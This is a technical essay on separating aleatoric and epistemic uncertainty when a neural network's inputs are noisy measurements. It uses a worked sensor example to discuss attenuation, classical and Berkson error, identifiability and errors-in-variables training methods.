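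Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give a second reason to keep the distinction, one with larger numerical consequences. Epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on each other, and an engineer who misclassifies the uncertainty may overlook this dependence. They write about structural reliability, but the same effect occurs in the running example.

Suppose a laboratory reads an item once and then wants to predict the average of 100 future labels of that item. Each label has a variance of 1.05 given the reading. All 100 labels share the same unknown ζ, so only the output noise averages out. The variance of the average is therefore 0.80 + 0.25/100, or about 0.80, which gives a 95% interval of ±1.76. Treating all the noise as independent between labels would give a variance of 1.05/100, or 0.0105, and an interval of ±0.20, which is almost nine times too narrow.

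Now suppose that the laboratory reads 100 different items once each and wants the average of their underlying values. If the reading errors are independent, averaging reduces the 0.80 to 0.008. When many predictions depend on one reading, however, they share its unknown error, and averaging them does not remove it. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" don't show which predictions share a reading, so the laboratory has to keep track of that separately.

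### The variance of the label at a given reading

Gruber and colleagues set the question of reducibility aside and define aleatoric uncertainty as a quantity, Var(Y | x), the variance of the outcome Y among cases with the same input x. Everything else that makes a prediction uncertain is epistemic. The definition is precise, and it doesn't depend on how anybody trains a network. To see what it implies for input noise, take all the items in the running example whose reading is x. Their labels average 1.6x, and each label differs from that average by

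y − 1.6x = ε_y + 2(ζ − 0.8x)

The first term on the right is the error in the label. The second is the difference between this item's underlying value and the average underlying value of items with the same reading. Squaring both sides gives

(y − 1.6x)² = ε_y² + 4(ζ − 0.8x)² + 4ε_y(ζ − 0.8x)

The next step is to average over all the items at that reading. The first term averages 0.25, the output variance. The second averages 4 × 0.2, or 0.80. The third averages zero, because the error in the label is independent of the true input and of the error in the reading. So

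Var(y | x) = 0.25 + 0.80 = 1.05

Gruber and colleagues give the general version, which in the notation used here is

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | ζ) | x] + Var(E[y | ζ] | x)

where E stands for an average. The first term is the average output variance among items with the reading x, and the second is the variance of their underlying values. The formula requires that the reading says nothing more about the label once ζ is fixed. That fails if, for instance, the room's temperature disturbs the sensor and the reference instrument together, because the two errors then tend to have the same cause.

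The 0.25 is the variance of the label given the true input. Gruber and colleagues call this the "error-free" aleatoric uncertainty and the 1.05 the "error-prone" version, and they describe the difference as an increase in aleatoric uncertainty. They therefore agree with Martin and Elster about the input's contribution but not about the output's, because they include the 0.25 in their total and Martin and Elster leave it out. This disagreement slightly weakens the claim that statistics favours Martin and Elster's usage, because Gruber and colleagues are statisticians writing explicitly from a statistician's point of view.

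The two papers differ much more in what they aim to predict than in what "aleatoric" means. Gruber and colleagues define the uncertainty of the outcome Y, which in the errors-in-variables model is the label. Martin and Elster want the uncertainty of f(ζ). Applying Gruber and colleagues' definition to f(ζ) gives Var(f(ζ) | x) = 0.80, which is exactly the part that Martin and Elster call aleatoric.

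A harder problem is deciding whether to condition on the true input or the reading. When Gruber and colleagues introduce their definition, they describe the distribution of Y given x as the true relationship, free of the impurities of collected data, and they include measurement errors among those impurities. Taken strictly, that would mean conditioning on the true input. The aleatoric uncertainty would then be 0.25, and the 0.80 would be part of the epistemic remainder. But when they discuss errors in the input, they condition on the reading and get 1.05. Both calculations are correct, and the definition alone does not determine which to use.

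Gruber and colleagues' treatment of omitted variables makes the choice look even more arbitrary. An unrecorded variable adds a squared-shift term to the variance of the label, and they remark that this term would count as epistemic relative to the fuller model that includes the variable. The same algebra applies to input noise. With ζ as the missing variable, the shift is 2ζ − 1.6x, and its average square is 0.80.

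They also point out that an omitted variable is the limiting case of a badly measured one. As the sensor in the running example gets noisier, the laboratory learns less about ζ from the reading. The 0.80 grows towards 4, the variance of 2ζ in the whole population, and the variance of the label grows towards 4.25. In the limit, a useless sensor leaves the same uncertainty as no sensor, so it would be strange to call the 4 aleatoric in the first case and epistemic in the second.

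Gruber and colleagues conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be distinguished only relative to a model and a set of data. For example, with no measurements of a die throw, all the uncertainty about the result is aleatoric, but measuring every relevant physical quantity would determine the result and leave no aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, citing Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, reach the same view. They give an example in which two classes overlap when a classifier has one feature but separate completely when it has a second. The second feature removes the aleatoric uncertainty in the overlap but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the classifier needs more data to learn a boundary in two dimensions.

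Haußmann and colleagues note a limit to this relativity, which is that the randomness of quantum events does not disappear in a richer model. This matters for predicting the next radioactive decay but less for a noisy sensor, because repeated readings can determine ζ closely even when each error has a quantum origin.

The relative view, that whether input noise is aleatoric depends on the model, is the most defensible account of how the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are used, and it explains why careful writers contradict one another. But a customer reading a data sheet can't apply it without knowing the model. The data sheet therefore has to specify the model too, or at least whether the stated variance is conditional on the reading or on the true input.

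### A separate name for the input's share

Another option is to treat input noise as a separate category. *Unified Uncertainties* writes predictive uncertainty as the sum of an aleatoric, an epistemic and an input term. A user who sees "input: 0.80, output: 0.25, parameters: 0.01" knows that the sensor is the main source of uncertainty, and also which terms to drop if only f(ζ) matters.

However, the paper still uses some of the old vocabulary. It describes input noise as part of aleatoric uncertainty because the noise comes from the sensor and more data does not reduce it. It then argues that the same noise becomes epistemic once the network has passed it through to the output, because the resulting spread depends on the network's equations.

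The argument is not convincing. In the running example, passing the noise through the function means multiplying it by two, which turns a variance of 0.2 for ζ into 0.8 for 2ζ. The units also change if ζ is a voltage and f(ζ) a concentration. But the function is known exactly, so applying it neither adds nor removes any ignorance. If the uncertainty about ζ is aleatoric, it is hard to see why the uncertainty about 2ζ should be epistemic. The argument would be stronger if the network's slope were uncertain, since part of the spread would then come from not knowing the slope.

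The name "input uncertainty" identifies the source of the uncertainty but not what would reduce it. It covers both a constant offset, which can be corrected using training data, and a fresh random error in each measurement, which can't. The input, aleatoric and epistemic terms also add up correctly only if they don't overlap. A plug-in network's fitted output noise already includes the sensor's error, so adding an input term counts that error twice. Despite these limitations, listing input uncertainty separately is the most useful of the naming schemes, mainly because readers can understand it without having followed the argument about "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

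### Starting from the decision

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) would abandon the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They argue that researchers want to discuss many different quantities but have only two words for them. They find that "aleatoric" alone is used for several, including the uncertainty that would remain after infinite data, the spread of the training data and the spread of the evaluation data.

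Input noise makes these differ. In the running example, the training labels have a variance of 1.05 at a given reading. If a laboratory evaluates the network against a perfect reference instrument, the values at that reading have a variance of only 0.80. The uncertainty that remains after infinite data is 1.05 if the network's user wants a label and 0.80 if the user wants the underlying value.

Their replacement starts from a decision in which someone has to choose an action a without knowing a quantity z, and a loss function ℓ(a, z) measures how bad each combination is. The uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action. If the action is to state a number and the loss is the squared error, the best action is to state the mean, and the expected loss is the variance. If the action is to state a probability distribution and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives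 to the true value of z, the expected loss of the best action is the entropy. Variance and entropy are therefore special cases, and the decision determines which one applies.

Reducibility then becomes a calculation. One specifies a policy for acquiring data, works out the average uncertainty after following it, and subtracts that from the uncertainty now. The answer depends on the loss, on the method of learning and on the policy, and Bickford Smith and colleagues make all three explicit. For squared error, a known function and an item that the laboratory has read once, the running example gives these results:

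| What the laboratory does next | Variance of f(ζ) | Variance of the next label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Collects more training pairs from other items | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Takes 3 more readings of this item | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Takes 15 more readings of this item | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Has this item labelled once | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Takes unlimited readings of this item | 0 | 0.25 |

Martin and Elster's definition relies only on the row for training pairs, while the argument for calling input noise "epistemic" is based on the rows for further readings. Once the numbers are shown side by side, the two camps have no facts left to disagree about.

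Bickford Smith and colleagues also recommend estimating what a realistic amount of new data would achieve, rather than dwelling on infinite data. This is good advice for a laboratory with a noisy sensor, because the second reading of an item lowers the variance of f(ζ) by 0.36, but the sixteenth lowers it by only 0.004. If each reading costs money, the laboratory should stop well before sixteen, whether or not it calls the uncertainty aleatoric.

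Unlike the pair of labels, the approach requires users to specify a loss function, which Bickford Smith and colleagues admit people often find hard. This is especially difficult for a calibration laboratory, because it will never hear about the decisions customers make using its certificates. It can't tailor the uncertainty to each customer, so it will probably keep reporting a standard deviation and leave customers to work out the consequences.

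The calculated reductions are also accurate only if the model behind them is. The table assumes independent errors. If the sensor makes the same mistake every time it measures a particular item, fifteen more readings will barely help, but the calculation will still give 0.06. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn about this sort of gap in general terms, and stress that a model's own uncertainty does not replace checking its predictions against outside data.

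### Probability as degree of belief

Subjective Bayesians regard this question as less important than it looks, because to them a probability always expresses somebody's degree of belief. Fowlie (2026) explains this position to physicists in *It's all in your head*, drawing on the statistician Bruno de Finetti, who declared that probability does not exist objectively. Fowlie's example is a computer program that prints either 0 or 1. It might be calculating the 10,000th binary digit of pi, or it might be using a source of physical randomness. In both cases, a person who doesn't know how the program works is uncertain about the output and describes that uncertainty with a probability.

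Fowlie allows that randomness can cause uncertainty. If the program is random, and all someone knows about it is that 30% of its runs print 1, they should believe to degree 0.3 that the next output will be 1. This probability is still a degree of belief, even though it is based on a frequency.

In the running example, the 0.80 then measures how unsure one laboratory is about 2ζ. A second laboratory with four readings of the same item has a variance of 0.24. Both variances are correct because the laboratories have different information, and neither variance is a property of the item. The sensor's error distribution and the spread of true inputs in the population are frequencies, and each laboratory uses them to form its belief. As in the GUM, the calculation is the same whether the uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance.

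This gets the arithmetic right and avoids much argument. It also fits input noise better than either traditional label, since a random process produced the error and the laboratory now doesn't know its value. But the laboratory can't decide from a single total of 1.05 whether to buy a sensor, label more examples or accept the result. A Bayesian can use the full joint distribution of ζ, the parameters and the errors, which contains all the numbers in the table above. A customer who receives only the total can't do this, so somebody still has to decide which parts to report separately.

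The laboratory also does not know the error distribution for certain. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* makes this point about the wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so their model of the randomness reflects incomplete knowledge and improves as the records grow. For the sensor, the figure of 0.80 assumes that σ_x is 0.5. If the real value is 0.4, the variance of f(ζ) after one reading is 0.55, and if it is 0.6, the variance is 1.06. A calibration study would narrow that range, but it would not reduce the error in a reading already taken.

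## Finding out how the input error arose and how large it is

So far, every figure for the running example has assumed a sensor error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A laboratory with a real sensor has to find that number and determine whether the readings scatter around the true values or the true values scatter around the readings. STRATOS, an initiative of statisticians that publishes guidance on observational studies, warns that adjusting for measurement error requires additional information about the type and size of the error.

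### Classical and Berkson error

Classical error, as in a blood-pressure reading, means x = ζ + e, where the error e is independent of the true input ζ. Berkson error means ζ = x + e, where e is independent of the reading x. Freedman (2021), in *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology*, illustrates Berkson error with an example from Joseph Berkson, who described it in 1950. A technician sets a pipette to a certain volume, and slightly more or less reaches the test tube. The technician chose the volume before the error occurred, so the recorded number can't depend on the error.

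Radiation studies can have classical error or Berkson error. *Shared Dosimetry Error in Epidemiological Dose-Response Analyses* gives the hypothetical example of islands contaminated by a nuclear accident. If every inhabitant wore a dose meter, the readings would have classical error. If researchers instead assigned every inhabitant the average dose for their island, the individual doses would scatter around that average, which is Berkson error. A single column of data can contain both types. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a study of household radon in which most people had their own imprecise measurement, while people with missing measurements were assigned an average for their area.

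The type of error affects the slope of a fitted line. Suppose the error in the running example were a Berkson error, still with variance 0.25. Putting ζ = x + e into y = 2ζ + ε_y gives

y = 2x + 2e + ε_y

The term 2e has nothing to do with x, so it behaves like extra output noise. A line fitted to enough data has the correct slope of 2, and the labels scatter around it with variance 4 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.25. With classical error, ζ = x − e, and the equation becomes

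y = 2x − 2e + ε_y

This looks almost the same, but e is now part of x. High readings tend to have positive errors, so the term −2e lowers their labels and the fitted slope drops to 1.6, an effect called attenuation.

The type of error also changes the prediction. For a reading of 2, the classical version of the example gives an underlying value of 3.2 with variance 0.80. The Berkson version gives 4 with variance 1.00, because the true input scatters evenly around the reading and so the reading is not shrunk towards the population mean. Martin and Elster write down a classical error, but their flat prior also gives 4 and 1.00, so in effect they treat it as a Berkson error.

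Processing can turn classical error into Berkson error. If the sensor's software reported 0.8x instead of x, the true input would scatter around the reported number with variance 0.2, independently of it, and the error would be Berkson. Freedman shows this with potassium in the diet. Researchers used people's questionnaire answers and a urine measurement to build an equation that predicts intake from the answers. On a logarithmic scale, the predicted intakes had a variance of 0.024, while the true intakes scattered around the predictions with a variance of 0.068, so the predictions captured only about a quarter of the real variation between people. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* notes that researchers often apply calibrations and calculations to a measurement before analysing it, so anyone who gets a dataset second-hand should ask how the inputs were processed.

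The argument above that Berkson error is harmless holds only for straight lines. If f is curved, the average label at a given reading is the average of f over the true inputs around that reading, and a plug-in network learns this average instead of f. *A generalisation of the method of regression calibration* reports simulations of a dose-response curve with a linear and a quadratic term. The 95% intervals for the linear coefficient had about the right coverage whatever the errors. The unadjusted intervals for the quadratic coefficient generally contained the true value too rarely, particularly when the Berkson errors were large, probably because the estimates were too high. Purely classical error also sometimes raised the estimates, although its textbook effect is to shrink them.

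### Why data alone may not separate the two noises

Suppose the laboratory knows that its error is classical, and has unlimited pairs of readings and labels. Everything in the running example is normal with mean 0, so three numbers describe the joint distribution of x and y completely. They are the variance of x, which is 1.25, the variance of y, which is 4.25, and the covariance (here, the average of x times y), which is 2. But the model has four unknowns, namely the slope β, the variance λ² of the true inputs, and the two noise variances:

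λ² + σ_x² = 1.25

βλ² = 2

β²λ² + σ_y² = 4.25

Every row of the next table satisfies all three equations.

| Slope β | Variance of true inputs λ² | Input noise variance σ_x² | Output noise variance σ_y² | Variance of f(ζ) after one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 1.8 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 2.125 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0 | 1.05 |

The row with slope 2 describes the real set-up, and the row with slope 1.6 describes the plug-in model, with a perfect sensor and very noisy labels. A million more pairs would not help the laboratory choose between them, because both produce data with the same distribution.

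A laboratory that only wants to predict labels can ignore this problem, because a new label at the reading x has mean 1.6x and variance 1.05 in every row. The best estimate of the underlying value is also 1.6x in every row. Only the uncertainty of that estimate differs, with a variance that ranges from 0 to 1.05. Martin and Elster want to report this uncertainty, but the training data can't determine it.

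A model is *identifiable* if different parameter values always produce different distributions of data. McCoy, Wooten and Peterson (2026) state in *Tree-Based Predictive Models for Noisy Input Data* that a straight-line model is not identifiable if the true inputs and the errors in the inputs and outputs are all normal with unknown variances.

### When data can separate them

The problem arises when a straight line is combined with normal distributions. Olav Reiersøl proved in 1950 that, for a straight line with normal errors, the data determine the slope if and only if the true inputs are not normal. This result is now standard in the measurement-error literature, including Wayne Fuller's textbook.

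Suppose, for example, that the true inputs ζ still have mean 0 and variance 1 but are skewed, with most slightly negative and a few large and positive, so that ζ³ averages 2. If the errors are independent of ζ and of each other, x²y averages 2β and xy² averages 2β², and dividing the second average by the first gives β. In the real set-up this ratio is 8/4 = 2, whereas a plug-in model with slope 1.6 would require 1.6, so the data now rule that model out. With normal inputs, ζ³ averages zero, so both averages are zero and the ratio is undefined.

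Curvature in the function offers another way to detect input noise. Suppose the function has a slope of 2 in the middle of its range but levels off at high inputs, as many sensors do when they saturate. On the steep part, input errors shift the label, and the labels at a given reading have a variance of about 1.05. On the flat part, input errors have no effect and the variance is only the 0.25 from output noise, so comparing the two variances reveals the input noise. Susanne Schennach and Yingyao Hu proved a much more general version in 2013. Without assuming a particular shape for the function or the distributions, they showed that the readings and labels alone identify the model, unless it belongs to a narrow family that includes the straight line with normal variables.

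These results hold for unlimited data, and I would not expect a laboratory to get far with them. Averages of cubes depend heavily on a few extreme points. The comparison of steep and flat parts assumes that the output noise is the same everywhere, but a network with a variance head lets that noise vary with the input, so it can reproduce the same pattern even when the sensor is perfect. Input noise also hides the curvature needed to detect it. *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling* (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026) notes that classical error in a single input is likely to make a curve look straighter than it is.

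Measurements of a system over time can supply the missing equations. *Subspace Based Identification of Errors-in-Variables Linear Descriptor Systems* (2026) deals with linear systems that have m measured inputs and ℓ measured outputs, all noisy. If d independent linear relations link the noise-free values, unique estimates of all the noise variances require d(d + 1) to be at least 2(m + ℓ). With one input and one output, 2(m + ℓ) is 4, so two relations meet this condition, but the single relation in the running example, y = 2x, does not.

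### Repeated readings, specifications and reference instruments

One fact from outside the data, such as the sensor's error variance or a slope known from physics, is enough to pick out a row of the table. McCoy and colleagues also mention the ratio of the true inputs' variance to the error variance, which is 4 in the running example. Their own method, which uses sums of decision trees instead of a neural network, assumes the error variance is known.

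The most direct way to estimate σ_x is to read some items twice. As with items labelled twice, half the average squared difference between the readings estimates the error variance, here σ_x². In the simulations of Thiébaut and colleagues, three teams of statisticians received data on 15,000 people and had to estimate the error variance from second readings on only 250 of them. With normal errors, 250 pairs give the variance to within about 9% (one standard error), while ten pairs give it only to within about 45%. In the running example, 250 pairs would give 0.25 ± 0.02. Each value in that range also implies a slightly different slope, so the variance of f(ζ) lies between about 0.71 and 0.89.

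Everything that counts as error has to be able to vary between repeated measurements. Freedman lists laboratory error, biological variation and fluctuations over time as sources of error in blood pressure. Two cuff readings a minute apart share the patient's mood, the time of day and the nurse, so their difference mostly reflects error from the cuff. That is the right comparison if the true input is the patient's pressure at that moment. If the true input is the patient's usual pressure, the difference greatly understates the error, and the second reading should come from another day. But after too long a wait, the difference may overstate the error because the usual pressure may itself have changed.

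Repeats don't show how large Berkson error is. A technician who sets the pipette to the same volume twice will write down the same number twice, however much the actual volumes differ, so somebody has to measure the volumes dispensed.

An easier way to find the size of the error is to look up the device's specifications. McCoy and colleagues consider it fairly reasonable to treat the error variance as known in medicine, because many errors come from devices whose variance is known. However, manufacturers often state limits instead of a standard deviation. If a data sheet gives only ±0.87, metrologists usually assume that every error within the limits is equally likely, and divide 0.87 by √3 to get a standard deviation of 0.5. Taking 0.87 as the standard deviation would overstate the variance threefold. A specification also covers only the error from the device itself. McCoy and colleagues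 predict medical outcomes from the diversity of a patient's gut bacteria, and much of the error in that measurement arises before any machine is involved. A stool sample contains only a tiny part of the bacterial population it represents, and that population changes with diet.

*Validation data* are the best source where a laboratory can afford them. They consist of a subsample of items whose true input was also measured with a much better instrument. The average difference between reading and reference shows any constant offset, which repeated readings would not show. The scatter of the differences gives σ_x. The differences can also show the type of error, since they are unrelated to the true input if the error is classical and unrelated to the reading if it is Berkson.

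*Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* reports that nutrition researchers repeat the questionnaire in a subsample if they think the errors are random, and use a reference instrument if they suspect systematic errors. The reference may also be imperfect, so the review advises testing how much the conclusions depend on it. If a reference in the running example had an independent error variance of 0.05, the differences between the sensor and reference readings would have a variance of 0.30, and the laboratory would attribute all of it to its own sensor.

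### Learning the input noise during training

None of this helps much if someone has downloaded a dataset and can't repeat the measurements. Martin and Elster remark that repeated measurements are rarely available in deep learning. In 2021 they tried having the network learn σ_x during training, as it learns σ_y, but with a flat prior the learned σ_x often shrank to zero. The revised paper describes this behaviour as overfitting.

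Their 2021 paper offers a partial explanation. Suppose training could set ζ separately for each reading, and always set ζ = x. Each reading would then have a probability density of about 0.4/σ_x, which grows without limit as σ_x shrinks. One of their simulated datasets has 300 points, so making σ_x ten times smaller would multiply the likelihood by 10³⁰⁰, more than any realistic misfit in the labels could offset.

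However, their method averages over the possible true inputs instead of choosing one, so this can't be the whole explanation. Two other causes seem likely. For a straight line with a flat prior, the averaged likelihood depends on σ_x and σ_y only through the sum β²σ_x² + σ_y², so nothing keeps σ_x away from zero. For a flexible network, a positive σ_x means that the network must match each label from a range of inputs, which makes it harder to fit the noise in individual labels. If training can shrink σ_x, the network can fit its training labels more closely, which would explain why the result looks like overfitting.

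Their 2021 remedy was to set σ_x = δσ_y and fix δ, so that the network had to learn only σ_y. Statisticians call this *Deming regression*, after W. Edwards Deming's 1943 book. It works in the running example if δ is right. The two noises are equal there, so δ = 1, and the row with slope 2 is the only solution with σ_x = σ_y.

δ is hard to choose. Martin and Elster suggest that 1 might be reasonable when both input and output are noisy and the data are normalised, meaning that each variable has been rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual before training. But rescaling changes the ratio. In the running example, the readings have a standard deviation of 1.12 and the labels 2.06, so the correct δ after normalisation is 1.84. Using 1 instead gives a slope of 1.84 and a variance of 0.49 for f(ζ), so the 95% interval would be ±1.37 when it should be ±1.75.

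For simulated data, Martin and Elster knew the noise and chose δ slightly below the true ratio, for instance 0.20 when the ratio was 0.07/0.30, because the learned σ_y also includes some of the network's misfit, making it too large. For real data, they compared prediction errors on held-out labels. On a dataset of Portuguese red wines, where a network predicts quality from 11 chemical properties, this suggested a δ of about 0.6. They present the comparison only as a way to rule out bad values, and it can do no more. In the running example, every row of the table predicts labels equally well, so the error on held-out labels would give no guidance.

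A fixed ratio is much more convincing when the same instrument measures both the input and the label. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation*, trained a network to learn the law of motion of a simulated system. The input was the measured starting point of a trajectory and the labels were later points on it, all with the same noise variance, so there was only one variance to estimate. Their estimates were too high, at 1.06 for a true variance of 0.5 and 10.55 for a true variance of 8, but closer than the 1.87 and 11.63 obtained from the ordinary prediction error.

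In the revised paper, Martin and Elster dropped the ratio and fixed σ_x itself before training. For the simulated datasets, they used the value that had generated the data. For eight of the nine real datasets, all normalised, they used 0.05. For the ninth, on naval propulsion, they used 0.025 because 0.05 made the prediction errors intolerably large. The values for the real datasets are guesses, and Martin and Elster come close to saying so when they write that without repeats σ_x has to come from prior knowledge or "a reasonable guess". These values are also small compared with that of the sensor in the running example, which would have a σ_x of 0.45 on the same scale.

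Fixing σ_x makes the assumption visible, and a laboratory that has measured its sensor's error can enter the result. But this does not make σ_y correct, because the revised method regularly resets σ_y to the typical prediction error on the training data. In the running example, that error has a variance of at least about 1.05, which already includes the scatter caused by the sensor. Martin and Elster suggest that a future version could treat σ_x as uncertain, with a prior that training can adjust. This seems the right direction, but when the data contain little information about σ_x, the answer will mostly reflect the prior.

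### Estimating the error in each reading

Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the individual errors with a method designed for noisy labels. The method estimates an error for each data point and adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels agree with the network's predictions. After each step, it shifts and rescales the estimates so that they average zero and have the right overall spread. For noisy inputs, Zhang and colleagues corrected the input readings instead of the labels.

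They say that the method can't handle input noise and label noise at once. If the function is y = x and both noise variances are 2, it may return any pair of variances that adds up to 4. This is a weakness of the method more than of the data. When we know that y = x, the covariance of x and y equals the variance of the true inputs, and subtracting it from the variance of x gives the correct input noise variance of 2. The method doesn't find this value because it uses only the differences between predictions and labels.

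They therefore tested input noise in the easiest case, with exact labels. They drew 1,000 true inputs evenly between 1 and 9, computed the labels from the function ζ(1 + sin ζ), and added normal errors to the inputs. The table shows their average estimates from a Bayesian network and from an ensemble of five networks. The second column gives the expected variance of the readings, which follows from their set-up.

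| True variance of the input error | Variance of the readings | Estimate, Bayesian network | Estimate, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.84 | 1.59 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 9.02 | 5.57 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 24.01 | 11.68 |
| 8 | 13.3 | 75.21 | 32.35 |

The estimates rise with the true noise, but much too fast. When the inputs were exact and the label noise had variance 8, the same method gave estimates of 9.03 and 9.34, only slightly too high.

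Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to how networks behave outside their training data. The method may move a reading anywhere, as long as the prediction there matches the label. Far from the data, a network can give similar predictions over a wide range of inputs, so the method can move readings far away without penalty, and each such move counts as a large error. The function they chose probably made this worse, because it rises and falls, so several quite different inputs share the same label.

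A simple check would have exposed most of the bad estimates. Independent classical error adds to the variance of the true inputs, so its variance can't be larger than that of the readings. Five of the six estimates in the last three rows exceed this limit, and 75.21 is more than five times as large as the limit.

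## Training a network on noisy inputs

Suppose the laboratory in the running example has measured its sensor's error and found σ_x = 0.5. It can still ignore this value and train an ordinary plug-in network on pairs of readings and labels. Most people do this, and for some purposes no other method does better.

### What a plug-in network learns

A network that minimises squared error on unlimited data learns the average label at each reading. In the running example, this average is a straight line through zero with slope 2/1.25 = 1.6, the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. The labels scatter around the line with variance 4.25 − 1.6 × 2 = 1.05. The plug-in model treats all of this variance as output noise, although the real output noise has variance 0.25.

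The drop in slope from 2 to 1.6 is *attenuation*. For a straight line, Ting gives the factor as

1 / (1 + σ_x²/λ²)

where λ² is the variance of the true inputs. Here the factor is 0.8, the same one that shrinks the posterior mean of the true input towards the population average. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 the slope falls by 1%, with a ratio of 3 by 10%, and with a ratio of 1 by half. Neither the number of training examples nor the output noise appears in the formula, so more data and cleaner labels don't help. Ting warns that people who see a model underpredict extreme values may wrongly blame noisy labels or a shortage of extreme examples.

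A more flexible model doesn't help either. Ting trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 1,000 noisy points from the line y = 2x, then plotted its predictions for 200 new readings against the true values. Accurate predictions would give a slope of 1, but the slope was about 0.9 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, 0.5 at a ratio of 1 and 0.1 at a ratio of 0.3, much as for linear regression. Penalising large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, made no difference. This is expected, because the network isn't overfitting. In the running example, it should predict 1.6x because that is the average label at a reading of x.

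### Where the plug-in network is already optimal

Attenuation biases predictions when items are grouped by true input, but not when they are grouped by reading. Items with a true input of 2 have an underlying value of 4, but their plug-in predictions average 3.2. Items with a *reading* of 2 have underlying values that average 3.2, so a prediction of 3.2 is right on average for them. The second grouping is the relevant one for someone who has only the reading.

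Applying the correct function to the raw reading gives 2x, which is a worse prediction than 1.6x. Its mean squared error is 1.00 for the underlying value and 1.25 for the label, compared with 0.80 and 1.05 for 1.6x. The prediction 2x does better only for items whose true input is more than 1.5 from the mean. These make up about 13% of the population, and nobody can identify them with certainty from a reading.

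This also holds for nonlinear relationships. Because the label noise averages zero, the average label at any reading equals the average underlying value. Predicting this average at each reading minimizes the mean squared error for both the label and the underlying value. A plug-in network trained on plenty of data is therefore already the best point predictor, provided new readings come from the same population and are as noisy as the training readings.

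Published comparisons mostly find similar prediction errors whether or not the model accounts for input noise. In their 2021 experiments, Martin and Elster measured prediction errors against noisy labels. Their errors-in-variables network and a plug-in network were practically tied for a function of one input, but the errors-in-variables network's typical error was 6 or 7% higher for a function of five inputs with 100,000 data points. In the revised paper, they found nearly identical errors on twelve of thirteen datasets. McCoy and colleagues compared their errors-in-variables trees with ordinary ones on two medical datasets. The mean squared errors were 19.5 and 19.1 for the number of days until a stem cell transplant takes hold, and 60.0 and 61.0 for body mass index. Both differences are much smaller than the standard errors.

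McCoy and colleagues explain why their method can do worse than ordinary trees, using a test function that jumps from −1 to 1 at an input of zero. At a reading of −0.2, their model predicts almost −1, while ordinary trees predict something near 0. If the label is 1, the ordinary trees have the smaller squared error. But in their set-up the true inputs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, so only about 3% of items with that reading have a true input above zero, and −1 is nearly the best prediction. The explanation works better close to the jump. At a reading of −0.05, about 32% of items have a true input above zero, and the best prediction is −0.36. Predicting −1 there would raise the mean squared error from 0.87 to 1.27, not counting label noise.

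This results from how the model makes predictions, and it can be avoided. An errors-in-variables model should average the function over the possible true inputs that could have produced the reading, which also gives −0.36. In the running example, the same averaging with the correct slope of 2 again gives a prediction of 1.6x.

### What modelling the input adds

The main gain from modeling input noise is a more accurate estimate of the underlying function. In the simulations of McCoy and colleagues, errors-in-variables trees had the lowest median error in recovering all four one-dimensional functions, even though they predicted noisy data no better. A scientist needs the underlying function to learn how a response depends on exercise itself rather than on questionnaire answers about exercise. Anyone whose future readings will have a different amount of noise also needs it.

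The other gain is that the 1.05 splits into 0.80 from the input and 0.25 from the output. A plug-in network gives the laboratory the right estimate of f(ζ), 1.6x, but no usable uncertainty for it.

Modelling the input can also describe the whole distribution of labels better. For the function with the jump, about two-thirds of the labels at a reading of −0.05 are close to −1 and the rest are close to 1. A network that outputs only a mean and a variance would fit them with a normal curve centred on −0.36, where there are hardly any labels. A plug-in network with a more flexible output distribution could fit the two clusters, but it would not show that input noise had caused them.

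### Martin and Elster's loss function

To recover f, a training method has to account for the true input without knowing it. Martin and Elster start from the probability of one training pair. If ζ were known, this would be p(x | ζ) p(y | ζ, θ), because the two errors are independent. Since ζ is unknown, they average over its possible values, weighted by the prior:

p(x, y | θ) = ∫ p(ζ) p(x | ζ) p(y | ζ, θ) dζ

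By Bayes' theorem, p(ζ) p(x | ζ) equals p(x) p(ζ | x), so

p(x, y | θ) = p(x) ∫ p(ζ | x) p(y | ζ, θ) dζ

The factor p(x) does not depend on the network's parameters, so it drops out. This leaves the probability of the label, averaged over the true inputs that could have produced the reading.

Multiplying these averages over all N training pairs, and then by a prior for θ, gives the posterior of the parameters up to a constant. For a network with thousands of parameters nobody can compute this posterior exactly. *Variational inference* replaces it with a simpler distribution q(θ) and adjusts q until it is as close to the posterior as possible. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, KL(q ‖ p), which is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Written out for this posterior, and without terms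 that don't depend on q, it becomes

− Σᵢ E_q[ log ∫ p(ζ | xᵢ) p(yᵢ | ζ, θ) dζ ] + KL(q ‖ prior)

where E_q is an average over draws of θ from q. The first part is small when the network assigns high probability to the labels. The second keeps the parameters from moving too far from their prior.

The integral over ζ usually has no exact solution either. Martin and Elster therefore draw L possible true inputs ζ₁, …, ζ_L for each reading and replace the logarithm of the integral with

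log [ (1/L) Σ_l p(yᵢ | ζ_l, θ) ]

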